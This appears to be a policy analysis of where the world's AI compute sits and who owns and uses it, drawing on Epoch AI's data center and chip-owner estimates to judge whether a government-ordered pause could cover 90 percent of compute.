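Pilz and colleagues think the gaps mostly reflect incentives. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, so they gain from publicizing successful projects. Google uses its own chips internally and has little reason to describe more than a few large systems. Cloud companies may announce only their biggest cluster, and Chinese companies may want to avoid attention from American regulators.

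Even for the 25 largest known AI training runs, Pilz and colleagues could find a plausible or confirmed matching system in only about half of the cases. They also left out chips whose location was too uncertain. For example, they excluded 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owned because they weren't sure the chips were all in one place.

Satellite images and permits reduce this dependence on publicity, because a company that issues no press release still has to cool its chips and, in many places, apply for permits. But someone still has to know which county to search, and news reports remain one of the main ways to find out.

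### Coverage since late 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the satellite-based database with 13 large sites, all in the United States. The number had grown to 86 by the September 2026 update listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | not stated | 26% |
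| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 (November 30) | 46% (90 percent interval 30 to 79%) |

The March figure shows how the calculation works. Epoch AI divided the compute operating at its listed sites by the compute sold up to three months earlier, assuming that chips take that long to install:

5.2 million H100e ÷ 20.2 million H100e = 26 percent

A rough calculation gives about the same answer as Epoch AI's for December. The five sites with the most compute at the end of November had 4.9 million H100e and 4.4 gigawatts of IT power between them, or 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. If the whole list had the same ratio, its 15.7 gigawatts would support about 17 million H100e. Projecting chip sales forward at their recent growth rate gives about 37 million H100e sold by early September, three months before the estimate:

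17 million ÷ 37 million = 46 percent

The close agreement is partly luck. The five largest sites probably have newer chips than the average site, so 17 million may be somewhat too high, and the sales projection could easily be off by several million.

Both percentages leave out delivered chips that are not yet running, which a pause would also have to cover. The world's stock has recently grown by about 25 percent every three months, so 46 percent of deployed compute is only about 37 percent of all delivered compute (46 ÷ 1.25).

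The rise from 26 to 46 percent in eight months overstates how much more concentrated AI compute became. Companies opened some enormous buildings, but Epoch AI also searched more thoroughly. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on August 4, 2026, and added 11 more in the next six weeks. Some of the added sites may already have been running for months or years.

Short-term changes can also occur because researchers record events late. According to Epoch AI's change log, Abilene's listed compute doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e between October 28 and November 1. Half of the increase came from buildings that Oracle had reported as delivered on September 10, and half from the two buildings whose opening date Epoch AI had estimated.

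Further searching can only add sites, so the coverage figure is a lower bound on the share of the world's compute in large data centers at a given date. The bound is rough because the estimate could be too high, with an interval that extends down to 30 percent, and because some listed sites are fairly small. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a threshold of roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, with a lower one outside the United States.

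Epoch AI argued in June that it had probably not missed many sites larger than the ones it knew about, because it searches for the largest first. An undiscovered site as large as the biggest campuses is therefore unlikely, but the other 54 percent could still include many unlisted sites of 100 or 200 megawatts.

### Operating sites and planned ones

Companies announce data centers years before they finish them, and press reports often add the planned capacity to what is already running. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites, either operating or under construction in July 2026, had about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That would mean 44 million H100e were deployed worldwide, but projected sales through the end of June come to only about 31 million. The 12 million very likely includes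 chips that weren't yet running.

Pilz and colleagues counted 830,000 H100s in operating systems and another 920,000 in planned ones, so including planned systems more than doubles the total. In an emergency, governments could switch off only the H100s in operating systems.

Plans also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. That requires seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and Oracle had delivered only six by September. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion there, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut the projected compute for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e in a single revision.

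A simpler mistake is to compare IT power at one site with total facility power at another. The 99 sites on the list have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power, so mixing them up introduces an error of about 30 percent.

### What the method cannot see

Amazon's standard data center is hard to measure by counting fans because it has no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI says such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but the cooling model does not cover this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack, though the existing buildings will presumably keep running for years. Epoch AI's early overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which relied on satellite images, suggests that the error can be large in either direction.

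With some exceptions, Epoch AI also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The old chips in them matter little, since all the AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 4 percent of the compute sold by late 2026. A larger concern is that owners may have put new chips into these buildings. Cloud companies already had many large data centers before the AI boom, and replacing the servers inside doesn't require the land clearing or roof construction that satellite images can show.

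Less evidence is available outside the United States. Many governments don't publish permits, and without permits researchers can measure a finished building but know much less about who owns it or how large it will become. Only three of the 86 sites on the list in September were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

Finding a building also doesn't always reveal who controls the chips inside. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner of a site in Ulanqab, China, from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new listing as speculative. It also named Meta as the likely chip owner at Cedar Rapids, and marked that as speculative too. In such cases, a government might have to send its order to the building's operator because it wouldn't know who owned the chips.

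## From giant campuses to small installations

The largest data center in Epoch AI's catalogue has about seventy times as much power as the smallest. In late November 2026, the five sites with the most compute were:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
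| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

Together they have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 listed sites. The other 94 average 120 megawatts.

The five largest sites hold 13.5 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, if the 99 listed sites together hold 46 percent. The listed sites averaged 1,050 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt in September, according to the site-by-site data that Globaia (2026) published from Epoch AI's catalogue. At that ratio, the 99 sites have about 16.5 million H100e, which would put the world total at about 36 million.

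The ranking changes quickly. In June, Epoch AI credited Prometheus with 760,000 H100e, but earlier in November Prometheus was not among its top five by either power or compute. Epoch AI then listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Some of these changes must come from revised estimates rather than new buildings.

The totals count only capacity that can already run. Epoch AI says this about its ranking by power, and the September figures support it. The 86 sites then on the list had 13.3 gigawatts operating and 35.7 gigawatts planned by 2030, so the total of 15.7 gigawatts for 99 sites can't include planned capacity. The list does include sites where nothing runs yet. In June, Epoch AI expected at least six of them to have no working chips before December. Excluding those six raises the average for sites outside the top five from 120 to 128 megawatts.

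Some of the capacity counted as operating may be idle. Core42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, leases two buildings at Lake Mariner in New York State. Epoch AI counts them as running but notes that a drone video from May showed no movement in the cooling fans.

### What a megawatt means in chips

The megawatts here include the servers and network around the chips. At sites where Epoch AI lists only one type of chip, each H100 accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts and each B200, a Blackwell chip, for about 2.1 kilowatts. That gives the following sizes:

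| IT power | Number of H100s | or number of B200s | Compute with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 690,000 | 480,000 | 1.2 million H100e |
| 100 MW | 69,000 | 48,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| 10 MW | 6,900 | 4,800 | 12,000 H100e |
| 1 MW | 690 | 480 | 1,200 H100e |
| 0.15 MW (one rack of B200s) | 100 | 72 | 180 H100e |

A 1-megawatt server room therefore has space for six or seven of the newest racks, and a 10-megawatt hall for about 67.

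Real sites vary more than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates about 190 H100e per megawatt at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, which it believes runs Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. It estimates 1,930 for a new Google building in Kansas City.

### How much compute is missing from the list

If the listed sites have 46 percent of the world's compute, and if the remaining compute needs as much power per H100e as they do, then:

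15.7 GW ÷ 0.46 = 34.1 GW worldwide

34.1 GW − 15.7 GW = 18.4 GW at sites that are not on the list

That could be 370 sites of 50 megawatts, 1,800 of 10 megawatts or 18,000 of 1 megawatt. The coverage estimate is very uncertain, and the number of missing sites changes almost ninefold between the two ends of its range:

| Share of compute on the list | Power elsewhere | If all sites are 50 MW | If all are 10 MW | If all are 1 MW |
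|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 4.2 GW | 83 | 420 | 4,200 |
| 46% | 18.4 GW | 370 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 30% | 36.6 GW | 730 | 3,700 | 37,000 |

The assumption about power per H100e is probably wrong too. Older chips need more power for the same compute, and the missing chips are probably older on average because Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. The estimate of 18 gigawatts is therefore more likely too low than too high. The list is missing about 19.4 million H100e, which would need 16 gigawatts if the chips were all B200s and 28 gigawatts if they were all H100s. If they were all H100s, the 99 listed sites would have 46 percent of the world's AI compute but only 36 percent of its AI power.

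### Which size is most likely

Some of the missing compute must be at medium-sized sites, because Epoch AI's threshold of roughly 100 megawatts for American sites excludes many of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many smaller data centers could add up to a significant amount of compute.

In the September data, at least 18 of the 86 sites on the list were running at less than 100 megawatts. Together they had 1.1 gigawatts, or 8 percent of the list's total. This is weak evidence of how many such sites exist, because Epoch AI was mostly looking for larger ones.

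Ownership is a better clue to where the missing compute is. The five hyperscalers held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they still do, they own about 25.5 million of the 36 million H100e. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, so the hyperscalers own at most 15 million of the H100e on Epoch AI's list. The other 10.5 million, more than half of the missing compute, would have to be in unlisted hyperscaler buildings or rented halls. This argument fails if the list really covers 79 percent of the world's compute, because everything the hyperscalers own could then already be on it.

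Hyperscalers rarely build small. Amazon's three operating buildings in Berwick, Pennsylvania have between 30 and 47 megawatts each. Microsoft has buildings of 28 and 47 megawatts at one of its San Antonio sites, and Google's three buildings in Papillion, Nebraska have 79 megawatts each. At 1,050 H100e per megawatt, the hyperscalers' missing 10.5 million H100e would need 10 gigawatts:

10,000 MW ÷ 90 MW = about 110 buildings

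10,000 MW ÷ 30 MW = about 330 buildings

There would be fewer sites where several buildings stand close together. But the number of buildings could be higher in older cloud regions, the groups of data centers where these companies have long rented out ordinary computing. AI chips there may take up only one hall of a building, with ordinary servers in the rest. Older sites can matter, as Epoch AI's few exceptions to its 2024 rule show. Microsoft opened a building near Des Moines, Iowa, in 2021 with an estimated 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. By March 2025, the site had four buildings and 156,000 H100e.

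Colocation halls, where a landlord rents space to several companies, are harder still to find. SpaceXAI has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 A100s in part of a shared building in Atlanta, at about 17 megawatts. Epoch AI knows about them because Business Insider found the numbers in documents filed with a county development authority. It could not have identified them from the cooling equipment, which also serves the other tenants. In Melbourne, the Australian company Firmus has announced 18,400 Blackwell chips for a building whose chillers could cool more than that. Epoch AI counts only the announced chips, so a building on its list can contain uncounted compute.

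Companies also convert existing buildings, which are easy to miss from above. CoreWeave's data center in Chester, Virginia, used to belong to the bank Capital One, and the site's first building now has room for about 22,000 H100s.

Industry counts are less helpful because they rarely separate AI from other computing. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's count of 831 data center sites under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, with more than 23 gigawatts of IT capacity, or about 28 megawatts per site. If the missing AI sites had the same average, there would be about 660. But many of the 831 sites are not for AI, and a few giant campuses raise the average, so a typical site is smaller than 28 megawatts.

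The least likely possibility is that the missing compute is spread across 18,000 sites of 1 megawatt each. If hyperscalers own more than half of it, at most 8.5 gigawatts remains for everyone else, and much of that belongs to neoclouds and Chinese companies that also build large data halls.

A mixture is more realistic than any single size. Suppose that 60 percent of the missing 18.4 gigawatts is at sites of 50 megawatts, 30 percent at sites of 10 megawatts and 10 percent at sites of 1 megawatt:

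11.0 GW ÷ 50 MW = 220 sites

5.5 GW ÷ 10 MW = 550 sites

1.8 GW ÷ 1 MW = 1,840 sites

These percentages are a guess, but they show that the total number of sites can be misleading. More than two-thirds of the 2,600 missing sites would be very small, and these small sites would have only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Inspectors could cover the other 95 percent by visiting the 99 listed sites and the 770 larger missing ones. That would be far more work than watching a few dozen campuses, but far less than searching every server room.

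### What different registration thresholds would catch

A government that wants a register of AI sites has to decide the minimum size at which a site must be listed. In the United States it would also have to define "data center", which isn't really a federal regulatory category, according to the policy newsletter Slow Boring. Published counts disagree partly because some count facilities and others count gigawatts.

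For a 90 percent cut, unregistered sites, refusals and exemptions combined can account for at most a tenth of the world's compute, or 3.6 million H100e. One way to judge a threshold is to calculate how many sites just below it would add up to that amount.

At a threshold of 100 megawatts, the answer is only 34. That threshold is almost certainly too high. It would exclude at least the 18 smaller sites already on Epoch AI's list, reducing the listed sites' share of the world's compute from 46 percent to about 42 percent. Unlisted sites above 100 megawatts would add some compute, but probably not nearly enough.

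With a threshold of 10 megawatts, 340 sites just under it would use up the permitted tenth. The world could easily have that many, counting company data centers and small cloud providers. In the mixture above, 1-megawatt sites have 5 percent of the compute, which is half of the permitted tenth.

At a threshold of 1 megawatt, it would take 3,400 server rooms just under the limit, and more if most were well below it. This threshold looks low enough for a 90 percent cut, as long as owners don't respond by splitting up their hardware. An owner with 10 megawatts of hardware could avoid registration by dividing it among eleven rooms, but this would cost some money and slow down jobs that need many chips working together.

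A threshold set in megawatts can also leave out sites with more compute than those it includes. A 150-megawatt threshold would include Alibaba's 169-megawatt Zhangbei site but exclude Google's 105-megawatt Kansas City site, which Epoch AI estimates has six times as much compute. A threshold in H100 equivalents avoids this, but inspectors then need to know which chips are inside. Power is easier to check from outside, so a register could reasonably require owners to report any site that exceeds either limit.

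The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a far lower threshold. Under the draft agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into a monitored facility. MIRI says this much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university lab has. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts. Holding a tenth of the world's compute would take about 225,000 clusters of this size, which would cost more than $110 billion.

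Article II of the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It* shows how little hardware it takes to exceed the limit of 16 H100e. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is over the limit, as is a group of 32 of Google's small v6e TPUs. Three H100 servers with eight chips each are over it if they are in the same building, but two are not, because they have exactly 16 H100e. A newer server with eight B200s comes to about 20 H100e and would exceed the limit by itself.

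The text also makes it harder to avoid its rules by splitting up hardware. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Chips divided among small rooms in the same building would therefore still count as one cluster. An owner would have to spread them over separate locations with only slow connections between them, which would make them much less useful for training a large model.

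The limit is this low because MIRI has a different goal from Buterin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to postpone superintelligence for as long as safety measures require, potentially decades. The draft bans any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. About 30 models had already used more than ten times that amount by 2025. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so if 16 of them ran at half their peak speed:

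16 × 990 trillion × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) = 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years

Someone with a cluster just under the limit would need about four years to reach the amount of training compute that is banned. With 1,000 H100e, a little less than the 1-megawatt threshold allows, it would take about 23 days. A threshold low enough to cut the world's compute by 90 percent can still leave clusters large enough for the training that MIRI wants to prevent.

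MIRI's threshold also requires much more work. The monitored facilities have to be few enough for inspectors to watch, so owners of small clusters would have to hand over their chips or move them. For an emergency pause of one or two years, moving hardware out of thousands of university labs would take a lot of effort and remove little compute.

### Whether large sites are gaining share

The compute at the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The world's total has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the largest site's share has been rising. If chips take three months to install:

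| Date | Largest site | World's deployed compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 200,000 H100e | 6.8 million H100e | 2.9% |
| End of March 2026 | 690,000 H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 3.4% |
| End of November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | about 36 million H100e | 4.1% |

The difference between the two growth rates may not be real. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied its size and date estimates, and the growth rate of the record for largest site ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. At the low end, the largest site's share of the world total would not be growing.

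The trend may also reverse soon. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. SpaceXAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1,530 megawatts, which would give it 1.8 million H100e at its current ratio of compute to power. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the expanded site would have less than 2.5 percent of the total by September 2027.

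The share held by all large sites matters more for a pause than the record does, and it could still rise. In Globaia's projections, the 86 sites from September grow from 13.9 million to 43.4 million H100e within a year. If the world's total keeps growing at its current rate, their share would rise from 44 to 55 percent, even if no sites are added to the list.

These projections already look too optimistic. They put the 86 sites at 17.9 gigawatts by December 1, but all 99 sites on the longer list had only 15.7 gigawatts at the end of November. Part of the shortfall arises because Globaia's chart shows capacity rising steadily before a building opens instead of jumping on opening day. If next September's figure is too high by the same proportion, the 86 sites will have about 48 percent of the world's compute then, only slightly more than this September.

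Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. If most of them are built and filled with AI chips, the number of sites that size could roughly double. But Uptime Institute also reports growing trouble with power supply, equipment and local opposition. Companies that can't get a giant campus approved may put their chips into several smaller buildings instead, which would give inspectors more sites to visit for the same amount of compute.

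## The five largest owners and the AI companies that rent from them

Splitting chips among more buildings gives inspectors more work but doesn't change who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI left out early 2026 because those data weren't final, and its *Data Insights* lists no newer share among findings from mid-September to early December 2026.

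| Owner | Compute, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million H100e | 25% | 4.25 to 5.85 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | not given |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% | not given |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 1.87 to 2.84 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | not given |

The ranges for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The other three figures are Epoch AI estimates that Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported without ranges.

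Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100e. With only its Nvidia chips, it would be well behind Microsoft and Meta.

Four of the five companies each appear to own more than a tenth of the world's compute, enough for any one of them to block a 90 percent cut. Meta may own less, because the low end of its estimated range is about 9 percent.

### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

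Google and Amazon keep the chips they design, so the hard part is working out who bought Nvidia's. Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to each of these companies, but it has repeatedly told investors how much of its data center revenue comes from the largest buyers. Epoch AI collected these statements:

| Quarter ending | Share of data center revenue | Nvidia's name for the group |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | cloud service providers |
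| January 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | large cloud service providers |
| July 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | top five cloud providers and hyperscalers |

Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta had no cloud business, so it presumably joined the group only in the last row. The original four had been buying half of Nvidia's data center products, and in that quarter all five together bought slightly more than half. The original four's share therefore fell, although the percentages look steady.

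Nvidia often sells chips to manufacturers that build servers and sell them to cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages count sales by final buyer. If they counted only direct purchases, the hyperscalers would have to buy half of what Nvidia sells directly from Nvidia, which is implausible because so much hardware passes through manufacturers such as Foxconn and Dell.

Analysts' estimates help divide the group's total among its members. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's entire revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3, Amazon at 7.5 and Google at 5.6. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024, with Microsoft at 485,000, Meta at 224,000, Amazon at 196,000, Google at 169,000 and Oracle at 125,000. Epoch AI combined the two sources into rounded averages, which give the four largest buyers 42.5 percent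 of Nvidia's revenue. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, and these companies presumably buy few gaming cards, so:

42.5 ÷ 0.88 = 48 percent of data center revenue

Meta's purchase plans allow a rough check of the analysts' figures, which imply that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been 12.5 percent of the Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. But Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

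The analysts' estimates mostly cover 2024, and Nvidia sold almost three times as much compute in 2025. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the shares to fit Nvidia's newer statements and the companies' capital spending. It kept Microsoft at 21 percent of data center revenue, raised Meta from 11 to 13 percent and Amazon and Google from 8 to about 9 percent each, and gave Oracle 7 or 8 percent. For the quarter ending January 2026, it lowered all five shares so that they totaled 53 percent.

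Meta's capital spending suggests that its share increased. If the share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024, which is implausible when AI was driving such fast growth in that spending. The same check works reasonably well for Microsoft, which also relies mainly on Nvidia. It is much less informative for Google, which spends heavily on TPUs, and for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses.

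There is less evidence for Oracle's share. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta spent in 2025. But it leases its data centers, so most of that money went to equipment, and Epoch AI estimates its share at somewhat more than half of Meta's. A share of 7 or 8 percent would mean that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025. Its Abilene campus had about 250,000 H100e by September, and Oracle has other customers besides OpenAI, so the estimate is consistent with what researchers can see from outside.

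Finally, large customers get more chips for their money. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds do. If *d* is the discount and *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market, their chips per dollar compared with the average buyer's are:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The top line is there because the hyperscalers' own discount lowers the average price. With half of the market, they get:

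5 percent discount: 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03

10 percent discount: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06

A company with 21 percent of the revenue therefore has about 22 percent of the chips.

These steps make the five companies' combined share more reliable than the split among them. Nvidia's statements limit the total, so if Epoch AI has attributed too many chips to Microsoft, it has probably attributed too few to one of the others. An order addressed to all five would cover roughly the same amount of compute even if the split is wrong.

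### Why half of Nvidia's revenue becomes 71 percent of compute

The five companies own around 60 percent of Nvidia's compute, according to Epoch AI. Their share is higher than 50 percent mainly because Nvidia usually left Meta out of the group, and partly because of the discount.

They own a much larger share of the chips made by everyone else. The table below combines the 60 percent with rounded estimates of the stock of chips at the end of 2025. For Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the stock is the sum of sales through about October and the last-quarter shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked*.

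| Chips designed by | World stock | Share held by the five | Held by the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.0 million H100e | about 60% | 7.8 million H100e |
| Google | 3.7 million | 100% | 3.7 million |
| Amazon | 1.3 million | 100% | 1.3 million |
| AMD | 1.2 million | about 70% | 0.8 million |
| Huawei | 0.8 million | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 20.0 million | 68% | 13.6 million |

Google's and Amazon's own chips make up a quarter of the world's compute, and in 2025 nobody else owned any of them. Including these chips raises the five companies' share from about 60 percent, their share of Nvidia's compute, to about 68 percent. That is 3 points below 71 percent, but the 60 percent is approximate, and the gap would close if the five owned 65 percent of Nvidia's compute.

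The breakdown of AMD's sales by customer is the least certain part of the table. By Omdia's figures, Meta bought about half of AMD's main chip in 2024, Microsoft 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI treats the shares of the two largest buyers as high-end estimates, because two customers rarely take 80 percent of a product. Moving AMD's share by 20 points changes the total by only about 1 point.

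The table also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Including them would raise the five companies' share a little.

### Three published figures for the same companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) now puts these companies' share of the world's AI compute at over 70 percent. Readers may also see lower figures. Epoch AI wrote "about two-thirds" when it released the data, and Network World wrote "more than 60%" in April 2026.

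The difference is mostly due to a mistake about Oracle. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that the "Other" category still included Oracle's Nvidia chips, so the total counted them twice. The correction on April 15, 2026 removed about 1 million H100e:

before: 14.2 million ÷ 21 million = 68 percent

after: 14.2 million ÷ 20 million = 71 percent

The correction left the five companies' total unchanged but reduced the compute owned by others from 6.8 million to 5.8 million H100e. This makes a 90 percent cut more feasible, because the 1 million H100e that had seemed to belong to unknown owners was Oracle's.

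The 71 percent has probably slipped since. At 53 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or about 55 percent of its compute after the discount, the five would have bought the following in the last quarter of 2025:

- **Nvidia:** 2.96 million × 0.55 = 1.63 million H100e
- **Google and Amazon:** 0.98 million + 0.22 million = 1.20 million H100e
- **AMD:** 0.23 million × 0.70 = 0.16 million H100e

That is 3.0 million of the 4.5 million H100e sold, or 66 percent. If they also bought 66 percent of the roughly 19 million H100e sold in the first three quarters of 2026, they now own:

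(14.2 + 12.5) ÷ 39 = 68 percent

The compute in Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. This could have pushed the share back up, but Google no longer owns every new TPU because Anthropic has started buying its own.

### Who uses the chips

At Abilene, the owner, the operator and the user are different companies. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, and OpenAI runs its work there. Epoch AI knows of no OpenAI stake in the campus.

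In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute the five best-equipped American AI developers used at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them:

| Developer | Compute used | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
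| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI used more compute than Oracle owned, though it owned almost none itself.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, 6 percent less than its first estimate.

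For Anthropic, the main source is a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that was probably Amazon's Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips, so Epoch AI used an average of 865 H100e per megawatt:

1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million H100e

An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at that time, and an Amazon campus in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million is believable even though the memo's writers had reason to distort the number.

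The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs involve much more guessing, because each lab shares its parent company's chips with other divisions. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which includes the Gemini models that companies pay to use. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research account for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

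4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 in operation = 3.4 million

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

3.4 million × 0.46 = 1.6 million H100e

The 35 and 57 percent figures could each be off by 15 or 20 percentage points, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide. A similar calculation puts Meta's lab at about half of Meta's running chips, an estimate Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy".

### Less than half of the world's compute

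Together, the five developers used 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running worldwide, so the developers' share was 38 percent. In May, Epoch AI had concluded from rougher estimates that they probably used less than half.

Slower installation doesn't change this conclusion much. If chips take two quarters to install, only 12 million H100e were running. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which lowers the developers' total from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent of the 12 million.

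The total also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could amount to a quarter of OpenAI's compute, or about 0.4 million H100e. An order to OpenAI wouldn't stop those copies of its models, because Microsoft controls the chips.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests it includes smaller language model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, must be one of the largest uses. Meta trains some of these models on thousands of chips, and it said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so it has good reason to use those chips heavily.

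The leading developers' share has probably risen since. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples in 2026 while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they will end the year with:

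18 percent × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 29 percent

### SpaceX as owner and landlord

SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and with it two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. Before the purchase, xAI owned most of the compute it used, unlike every other major company focused purely on developing AI, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells. Together they had 554,000 H100e, or about 3.5 percent of the compute then running. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e. Including Colossus 1, SpaceX now has about 1.75 million H100e, nearly 5 percent of the 36 million running worldwide. A cutoff meant to capture 90 percent of compute can miss only 10 percent, and leaving out SpaceX would account for nearly half of that.

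SpaceX rents some of these chips to other companies. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, starting in October. If governments ordered only the five hyperscalers to switch off their own chips, Google could move its most urgent work to Memphis, and Anthropic could keep working there too.

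Lists of data center users go out of date quickly when the users rent. Epoch AI's table of sites that have held the record for size lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in the row for September 2024, but Anthropic started using the site 20 months later. Lists of owners need updating too, since SpaceX bought xAI during those 20 months.

### What an order to the five owners would stop

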